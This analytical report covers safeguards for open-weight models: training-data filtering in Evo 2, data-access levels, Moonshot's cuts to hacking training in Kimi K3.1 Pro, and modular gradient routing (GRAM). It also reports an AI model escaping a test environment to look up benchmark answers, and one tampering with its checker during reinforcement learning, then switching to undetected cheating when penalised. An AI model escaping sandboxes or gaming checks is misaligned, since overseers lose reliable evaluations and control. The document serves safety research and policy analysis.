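In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested the exclusion of viruses that infect humans from Evo 2's training data. They further trained the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 of these viruses and, for comparison, trained another copy on bacteriophage genomes.

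Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely letters a model is choosing between. Random guessing among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4. On 12 viral genomes held back from further training, Evo 2's median perplexity was 3.83 before that training, 3.73 after training on bacteriophages and 3.55 after training on human viruses. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. On the viruses it had trained on, the model reached 2.16, but it may have memorised parts of them.

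In the other test, Black and colleagues measured how well each model could identify immune escape mutations, which help a virus avoid antibodies. They used the spike protein of SARS-CoV-2, which was not in any model's training data. A perfect model would score 1 and a random one 0.5. The original Evo 2 and the bacteriophage version did no better than chance. The version trained on human viruses scored 0.59, compared with 0.8 for a specialised tool.

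The further training restored some of the lost ability, but not much that would be useful in practice. Black and colleagues could not say what share had returned, because they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. An unfiltered version might have scored 0.8 on immune escape, which would mean that most of the filter's effect remained, or 0.6, which would mean that the further training had undone it. They also had to shorten the DNA sequence the model could process at once from a million letters to 4,096, which may have lowered its performance. And they tested only the model's predictions, not whether it could design viral sequences.

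*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes another evaluation of the same version of Evo 2. The researchers also examined the model's internal values for relevant knowledge that a test of its output might miss. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* explains that such knowledge can persist in a model without further training. A developer who checks only a filtered model's output could therefore overestimate how well the filter worked.

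### What vaccine and antiviral research loses

Predicting immune escape could help someone make a virus more dangerous, but vaccine designers also want to be able to do it. Black and colleagues acknowledge that limiting what models can do with viruses may hinder vaccine design, especially in an epidemic, when speed matters most.

Uses of ESM-2 suggest what research could be lost by leaving viruses out, because its developers kept viral proteins in the training data, including the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein. *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories* used the model to study mutations in that protein and concluded that such models can help scientists understand new viruses. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes a project that adapted ESM-2 with data on how fast past variants had spread and how well they avoided antibodies, so that it could learn how changes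 to the spike protein affect a new variant.

Virology laboratories with the right skills can also undo a filter by adding the missing proteins, for the same $80 an attacker would spend and without having to hide it. The filter is then a small nuisance to both. Laboratories without those skills lose more, because they have to wait for someone else to publish a suitable model, which attackers could also download.

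Some developers deliberately train models on viruses. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents LucaVirus, a model for virology, and notes that technical and biosafety problems have limited the use of the ESM and Evo models in that field. The developers of another viral model, *Protein Set Transformer*, judged the risk of misuse to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. Each developer decides separately which viruses to include, and filtering Evo 2's training data gives less protection if a comparable model is trained on the viruses that Evo 2 left out.

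### Controlling access to the data

Since further training needs data, governments could try to restrict the data as well as the models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for controlling access to training data.

| Level | Main kinds of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
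| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect and move between species | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease and avoid immunity or treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening before access, plus the strictest monitoring |

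At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their code there and could take out only results that had been checked. They could not take out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, but rarely for training large AI models, which needs far more computing power.

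More than 100 researchers at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such controls are promising because computing is cheap and widely available, while producing biological data takes money and expertise. They also think the controls could make it safer to publish models, since attackers would lack the data to reverse the filtering of their training data.

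Maiwald and colleagues' results partly support this, because their models needed data from a virus family to become good at predicting that family's proteins. But a filtered model also regained part of its lost ability to judge mutations in viral proteins when they trained it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, so controlling viral data wouldn't preserve a filter's whole effect. The evidence and the proposal also come from overlapping groups. All six researchers who ran the Evo 2 experiment are among the proposal's authors, and two of them worked on the protein study.

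The proposal's biggest limitation is that it covers only newly created data. Both experiments restored abilities with sequences that were already public, so the new rules would not have stopped either one. The rules would be more effective for future measurements of what particular mutations do, which Bloomfield and colleagues expect to be especially important for dangerous abilities. They concede that this is an assumption, and that several existing models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. If larger models can learn most of what they need from public sequences, restricting the measurements will achieve much less.

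Scientists also have reason to worry about delay. The committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and researchers have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues want to avoid this with clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and appeals to an independent body. They want Congress to create a Pathogen Data Board, whose rules would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists, and to fund a secure platform that small laboratories could use. This would be expensive, and would work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopted similar rules.

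*The time window before biological AI spreads* raises a different problem, which is that outsiders can't easily evaluate what a model might be able to do if they can't see the dataset it was trained on. Restricting data could therefore make dangerous models harder to recognise as well as harder to build.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly can save lives. Vaccine researchers would then have the data when they most need it, but attackers could also download it and keep it after the outbreak ended.

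## Cutting hacking data from an open model: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Biology filters remove facts and sequences from training data, but hacking is largely a practical skill, and a model can get better at it by practising. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to limit both hacking information and hacking practice in the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. It launched the model in its apps and API on 23 October 2026. It released the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

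Moonshot removed hacking material from the later stages of training because it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which Moonshot had released in July. The company used much more computing power for post-training this time, especially for reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a task, software checks the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Each task needs an environment, such as a copy of a program that the model can run and change.

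As this training grew, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That may be true of the mid-training data, but somebody must have chosen to include the security tasks.

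Removing documents about a type of flaw reduces the information the model gets, while removing tasks reduces its practice at searching for a flaw, writing a program to exploit it, working out why the program failed and trying again. If only the tasks are removed, the model still keeps any information it learned earlier. Tasks are probably easier to sort than documents, because someone had to build each task's environment and decide what counts as success.

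### What Kimi K3 already knew

Moonshot did not repeat pretraining, so these cuts could not remove whatever K3 had learned about security at that stage. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the launch, infers from the mid-training cuts that the company did more than add reinforcement learning to the finished K3. It may have gone back to an earlier version and repeated the later stages, but that version would already have learned from K3's pretraining corpus. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their biology models' data from the start.

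Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's abilities in July, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. They compared K3 with US models, whose safeguards they switched off to measure those models' full abilities.

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets towards being able to run any program on the target (arbitrary code execution). The other, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The figures below come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.AI, had been the best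 open-weight model at hacking.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to the point of arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was well behind the leading models at hacking but still capable. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had left a route through it. K3's safeguards didn't stop any of this work, although Moonshot could have filtered requests while only it had the weights.

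Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### Moonshot's own test

Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the released model with a version trained without them. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Each model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's usual defences switched on.

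| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3's. The cuts removed about a sixth of that gain:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 0.17

The failure rate, however, doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Which figure matters more depends on what an attacker needs. An attacker who needs to exploit only one of five flaws will almost certainly succeed with either version. If an attack needs five exploits in a row, and each works independently at these rates, the chance of success falls from about 61% to about 35%.

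Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain. All four scores are consistent with a 21-task test on which the models solved 7, 19, 17 and 18 tasks. If the test had 21 tasks, the cuts lowered the model's score by two tasks. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time, assuming the tasks were independent. A test with 42 or 63 tasks could give the same percentages, and the difference would still be weak evidence.

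The released model solved ten more of the 21 test tasks than K3, even though Moonshot had removed the security material it identified. That increase is much too large to be chance. Moonshot may have missed some security material, but the model probably learned most of what it needed from general training.

### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

Suppose a program sometimes crashes because it writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. To fix it, a programmer has to find an input that causes the crash, trace where the extra data goes and work out what it overwrites. An attacker does the same, then adjusts the input so that the extra data overwrites something useful, such as the address of the next instruction. A model that learns to debug such programs therefore learns most of the steps of an attack.

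Reinforcement learning makes the overlap larger. Ordinary programming tasks reward a model for reading unfamiliar code, using tools, running tests and persisting after a failure, all of which help with exploits. A filter could remove every task labelled "security" without removing any of this practice. Public databases show which proteins come from viruses, but no comparable label separates the programming skills that help attackers from those that don't.

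K3.1 Pro is good at programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on realistic programming tasks through a command line, Moonshot measured 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. K3.1 Pro came first on a test of long programming jobs, with 51.7% against 46.3% for Opus 5.5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, got a similar Terminal-Bench score of 67% for K3.1 Pro, compared with 13% for K3.

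These scores suggest that the cuts did little general damage, but the comparison is with other models, not with the version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts. K3.1 Pro scored 31.5% on ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding whole programs, while the best closed-weight model scored 65%. There is no evidence that the cuts caused this gap, and K3.1 Pro was also far behind in scientific computing, which has little to do with hacking. Moonshot could show whether the cuts hurt programming by publishing programming scores for both versions.

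### The released model against Claude Mythos 5

Artificial Analysis also tested K3.1 Pro's security skills. On the CyberGym test, K3.1 Pro scored 95%, up from K3's 58% and slightly above the 93% for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, which is open only to vetted defenders. On a broader index of hacking skills, K3.1 Pro scored 64%, K3 41% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57%. On Moonshot's test, by contrast, K3.1 Pro had scored below the DeepSeek model.

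In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations in June. The first network, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, and the model starts inside it. The second is an advanced version of Doing Life, where the model starts outside with no passwords and has to get in through a vulnerable website. The third, Zero Energy, has no planted route and no known weakness.

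Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives these results:

| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed 3 of 10 attempts, reached step 20 of 23 on average | Completed 2 of 10 attempts, reached step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Completed none, reached step 21 of 23 at best |
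| Zero Energy | Completed none of 12 attempts | Completed none of 12 attempts |

With so few attempts, one extra success doesn't show that K3.1 Pro is the better attacker, and AISI concluded only that the two are comparable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already beaten Zero Energy, so the best closed-weight models are still ahead.

AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison but used K3.1 Pro as released, without a jailbreak or any retraining. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). An attacker without the hardware to run such a large model could therefore rent access to it cheaply.

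The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI cautioned that success on them doesn't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. AISI also didn't test exploit development, which Moonshot had measured. The cuts may have weakened K3.1 Pro at writing exploits while leaving it as good as Mythos 5 at moving through a network with known techniques. AISI would have needed to test the version without the cuts to find out whether they also affected network attacks.

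### How far open models lag behind

AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed-weight ones by finding the earlier closed-weight model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months on hacking tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

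The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests and because a model may get stuck if it is bad at long tasks in general. AISI also thinks its methods slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it did not adapt them to each model.

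In July, AISI couldn't tell whether open-weight models would soon match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro launched about four and a half months after Mythos 5 and performed comparably, so open-weight models still trail closed-weight ones by roughly the usual time. Cutting hacking data evidently didn't make K3.1 Pro lag more than usual, though it might have matched a newer closed-weight model without the cuts.

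Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the closed-weight abilities of late 2026 to reach open-weight models during 2027.

### Did K3 learn from filtered answers?

The Decoder suggested in July that K3 might have been weak at hacking because of another company's filters. A developer can also distill a rival's stronger model, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Claude Fable.

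Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but little about exploits. A model trained on it might do well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench, as K3 did. This is a hypothesis, because the test results don't show what Moonshot trained on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also considers the model "somewhat distilled", but he estimates it was about six months behind the closed-weight frontier overall. AISI's estimate for hacking was four to seven months, so K3 may not have been unusually weak at hacking.

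Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which shows that it struggled with long practical tasks even when they had nothing to do with attacks. CAISI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones in hacking since early 2025, long before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with hacking classifiers in April 2026. Because of the June suspension, Fable had been available to the public for only about 18 days when K3 came out. Moonshot could have collected many answers in that time, or used older Claude models, but a general lack of practice at long tasks explains K3's results at least as well.

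If the hypothesis is right, Anthropic's access control also filtered a competitor's training data. But the effect was short-lived. Three months later, the version of K3.1 Pro trained on the uncut data solved 90.5% of Moonshot's exploit tasks.

### Moonshot's case for publishing

Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review, and that these abilities should spread gradually. This argument has some merit. A hospital can run the model without sending its code to another company, and an independent penetration tester excluded from Anthropic's Red Team tier can use K3.1 Pro without applying for access. The cuts have little effect on these users, since the model lost at most a small part of its skill.

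The same is true for attackers. Moonshot points out in its defence that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed-weight models that have been public for at least three months. But the public versions of those models come with filters and refusal training, while the public can use all of K3.1 Pro's skill. According to AISI, it is the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on these tests. It therefore extended what people can do without anyone's permission, even though the best closed-weight models are more skilled.

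Maier praises Moonshot for publishing a comparison of the model with and without the cuts, which few developers do, but points out that outsiders can't check it. Both the comparison and the claim that the model trails its closed-weight rivals rest on internal tests. Independent evaluators can test the released weights, but they would also need the version trained without the cuts to measure what the cuts achieved.

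Moonshot also gave no figures for tamper resistance. Someone with suitable exploit tasks could resume the reinforcement learning and perhaps restore what the cuts removed. Training a model this large takes more hardware than most individuals have, but a professional team could probably do it. The team might not bother, because the released model already solves 81% of the tasks and full restoration would raise that only to about 90%.

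## One training run, different versions for different users

Moonshot had to choose one level of hacking skill for everyone who would download K3.1 Pro. A developer that keeps its weights private could instead give the public a model that lacks a dual-use skill and give vetted users a version that has it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's access tiers come close to this, but they mostly relax the safeguards on a shared model, so the public version still has the skill.

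### A model for every combination

The direct way to do this is to train separate models on separately filtered data. A developer that considers virology and hacking sensitive needs four models: one with neither subject, one with virology, one with hacking and one with both. Every further subject doubles the number, because each existing version now has to come with and without it:

number of versions = 2ⁿ

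where n is the number of sensitive subjects. Four subjects make 16 versions, and ten make 1,024. By the *FinGPT* estimate, BloombergGPT cost $2.67 million to train, so 16 models of that modest size would cost about $43 million.

The developer can skip combinations that nobody needs. If no customer needs more than one of four sensitive subjects, five models are enough, one for each subject and one with none of them. But the developer still has to do five times the training and keep five models running, some of them for only a handful of laboratories.

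In branching, the developer trains one general model on filtered data, then fine-tunes a copy for each sensitive subject, which takes less compute than training each version from scratch. To avoid running full copies, the developer can instead train adapters, small sets of extra weights that attach to the unchanged general model. The most common type is LoRA.

### Choosing where a model stores a subject

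Adapters add knowledge of a subject after the general model is trained. Another approach trains the model on everything at once but controls where in the network each subject is stored. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight, so what a model learns about viruses spreads through the whole network. Michaud and colleagues found in pruning experiments that removing a skill afterwards can be hard.

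Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed choosing the place in advance. During training, an algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies this by a mask:

routed gradient = mask × gradient

A mask of 1 lets an example change a weight as usual, and a mask of 0 blocks the change. If the mask is 0 everywhere except in one group of neurons, the model can store what it learns from that example only in that group.

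In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single internal value. That value also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed those words. They call this absorption. Once some neurons are useful for a subject, the model also uses them on related, unlabelled text. These neurons reduce the error on that text, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

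The researchers also tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters by routing only 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "PCR". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the model's error more on ordinary web pages (by 1.94) than on biology papers (by 1.69). The researchers then repaired the model with a little training on web pages and tried to restore the virology with two biology papers. The error ended up 0.18 above its original level on biology papers but only 0.03 above it on web pages, so some of the removal had lasted.

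Igor Shilov and colleagues developed a less damaging version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They switched the removable neurons off while the model trained on some of the general text, so that it learned to work without them. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and then deleted its biology neurons. Restoring its knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained on data filtered to remove biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. After RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford also tested, it took 13 million. Shilov's method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

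### How GRAM works

Both groups of researchers wanted to permanently remove a model's knowledge of a subject. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) instead lets a developer keep several subjects and switch each one on or off. Roland and colleagues developed it at AE Studio, a company that worked with Anthropic on the research.

Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. For an input x, the layer then computes

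output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + mₙ × moduleₙ(x)

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

When a batch of training text is about virology, the core and the virology module both help to predict it, while the other modules are off. The algorithm always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main tests). Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the strictest version, in which the core never learns from such text.

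If the next batch is general text, the core predicts it and learns from it. In one out of five such batches, the algorithm also switches on a module at random, which teaches the model to handle general text whichever modules are on.

After training, the operator sets the switches for each user. A vaccine laboratory gets the core and the virology module, and the public gets only the core. The operator can also set a switch between 0 and 1 to give partial access. In a model with 800 million parameters, turning up a module gradually improved performance on its subject and did not affect performance on general text.

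The researchers first tried GRAM on children's stories, with modules for topics such as aliens. They gave the model the start of a story in which a boy, Samuel, wakes to a whirring noise outside his home. The model had Samuel find a small alien in his yard when the alien module was on, and see tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

### One model against five

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language they used to represent specialised code.

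They scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything:

score = training the ordinary model needed to reach the same error / its whole training

A score of 1 means the restricted model predicts a subject as well as the ordinary one. A score of 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training. The table gives averages over five versions, one with no sensitive subject and four with one each. The unlearning method, MaxEnt, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. The figures come from the project page by Roland and colleagues.

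| Method | Training cost | Models to run | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 5 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtered model with adapters | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Unlearning | 1 | 5 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

With a fifth of the training, GRAM did nearly as well as five filtered models. It did better than them on the subjects it kept, but that may be partly because the researchers trained it on the sensitive text three or four times as often as that text's share of the data would imply. The adapters did about as well as GRAM in this test, so developers have little reason from it to prefer GRAM, which is more complicated.

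GRAM did better when a user needed several subjects at once. These are the scores with only the virology part switched on, and with all four on:

| Text | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | Adapters, virology on | Adapters, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
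| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

GRAM's modules can be combined with only a small loss, unlike adapters, which interfere with one another. In principle, one training run with four modules can therefore give 16 versions of the model.

The table also shows that the removal was uneven. Without the relevant module, the model knew almost no Lisp, but it predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the ordinary model did after 76% of its training. One likely reason is that the researchers labelled whole datasets. They took Lisp out of the general code, but an educational web page about computer security or viruses counted as general text, so every version could learn from it. The filtered models' training data had the same gap, so GRAM matched a fairly weak form of filtering.

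### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, with only virology kept. These are the average scores for the three removed subjects:

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering after retraining | GRAM after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
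| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

As the models grew, GRAM stayed close to filtering, and both removed more capability relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But in absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues point out. Someone who wants help with an attack cares about the absolute level. The researchers trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.

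Even at 5 billion parameters, a score of 0.42 means the ordinary model needed less than half its training to do as well. Rathi and Radford's document filter set their largest model back about 30-fold on medicine. They measured the effect differently and removed a much larger subject, but the contrast suggests that better labels would improve GRAM more than better routing would.

### When half the labels are missing

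The researchers tested the effect of missing labels by hiding the labels on half the training data for models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters have to treat unlabelled text as general, so sensitive material gets into the shared weights. GRAM trains the core and all the modules on unlabelled text, and absorption should draw most of the virology into the virology module.

With every sensitive subject switched off, GRAM scored 0.60 on those subjects, while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85. GRAM's score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Its low score on the sensitive subjects is the best argument for GRAM, because no developer has perfect labels.

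However, a short attempt at retraining shrank GRAM's advantage from 0.25 to 0.09, because its score on the removed subjects rose to 0.76 while the filtered model's stayed at 0.85. The researchers also hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those with unusual vocabulary. Absorption may not work as well if a module has never been trained on anything like them.

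### Training the missing skill back in

To test retraining, the researchers deleted the modules and fine-tuned what was left on 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens. In the main comparison, this raised GRAM's score from 0.54 to 0.63. With unlearning, the score rose from 0.46 to 0.91, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

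That was a small attack. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as many tokens to attack their own filtered biology models. Roland and colleagues expect a much larger attack to recover part of a removed subject.

The fixed size of the attack also makes the larger models look more resistant than they are. Half a million tokens was about 22% of what the smallest model would normally have been trained on for a subject, but only 0.2% for the largest. A real attacker would use more if half a million tokens weren't enough.

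### A restricted library for trusted users

In a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a much simpler approach. A developer could filter dual-use knowledge out of a closed-weight model and put it in a database that the model may search only when working for a trusted user. If a vetted virologist asked a question, the system would add relevant papers to the prompt and the model would answer from them. Anyone else would get the same model without the database.

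This should work to some extent, because filtered models can use facts given in the prompt. It needs only one filtered model and no new training method. The operator can add or withdraw a paper in minutes, give different users access to different papers, and record what each user reads.

The footnote is only a suggestion, and the experiment behind it used easy questions that were each about a single abstract. A virologist's real questions may depend on dozens of papers and on background that the filter also removed. A database is also a poor substitute for practice, so a model that has never tried to write an exploit won't become good at it by looking up a manual.

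Members of the public could also find documents themselves and paste them in. A commenter on Roland and colleagues' forum post raised a similar objection to GRAM, asking whether it would still help once models could work out missing knowledge or read it in the prompt. The reply was that the developer of a closed-weight model can monitor what users paste in, and that an attacker would need computing power to make a model read huge amounts of virology. Both points are reasonable, but the first relies on request filters, which these methods were supposed to make less important.

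### Leaks, bad vetting and overlapping skills

In the model with 800 million parameters, each GRAM module had about 49 million weights, which would fit in a file of roughly 100 megabytes. A module is probably useless without the core it was trained with, so a thief would need both.

The danger is greater if the developer publishes the core. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dual-use modules before releasing a model's weights. If the developer kept those modules for vetted customers and one leaked, anyone who had downloaded the core could add it and gain the missing skill without any training. Separately trained models don't have this weakness, because a leaked model doesn't improve the copies that people already have.

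An attacker could use a leaked database with any model, or without one. If the database held only published papers, the leak would reveal little new information, but it would save the attacker the work of collecting text to undo the filter.

If the operator approves the wrong person, GRAM at least limits the mistake to one subject. A fraudster who passes as a virologist gets the virology module but not the hacking module. Within virology, though, only refusals and filters would restrict the fraudster, as with today's tiers. A database gives the operator more control, because the operator can limit how many documents a user retrieves and look for odd patterns in those retrievals.

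Neither method does much about harmful skills that overlap with harmless ones. Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing could in principle isolate a narrower part of biology than a filter can, but they accept that removing a skill may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. GRAM's score of 0.76 on cybersecurity, using academic papers, is discouraging. Practical hacking probably overlaps with ordinary programming even more than those papers do, as Moonshot's experience suggests. A database has the same problem, because withholding documents about hacking leaves the model's programming skills intact.

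A finer division might help with facts, even if it doesn't help with skills. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a related method that isolates many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects.

### Is anyone using this?

Anthropic has said it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. No developer is known to offer the kind of restricted database O'Brien and colleagues describe.

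The published tests of GRAM only measured how well models predict text. Nobody has shown that the modules stay separate when a developer post-trains such a model to be an assistant, and that training might spread knowledge of a subject back into the core.

There is some evidence that routing can work at that stage. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it during reinforcement learning to stop models from cheating. An 8-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could earn full marks by tampering with the test that checked its answer. The researchers' monitor could detect only one of three ways of tampering. When they penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model learned another kind and used it about 26% of the time. When they instead routed the detected cases to a removable module and then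 deleted the module, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero.

Moonshot found that models also pick up hacking skills in reinforcement learning, so a developer might be able to route that training to a module in the same way. Ward and colleagues tested this on cheating, which a model can give up without losing anything useful, but exploit writing overlaps far more with the work that customers pay for.

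Developers also have to choose GRAM's modules before pretraining begins. If they recognise a new danger a year later, they can rewrite a classifier's rules and retrain it, but they can't easily move knowledge out of the core.
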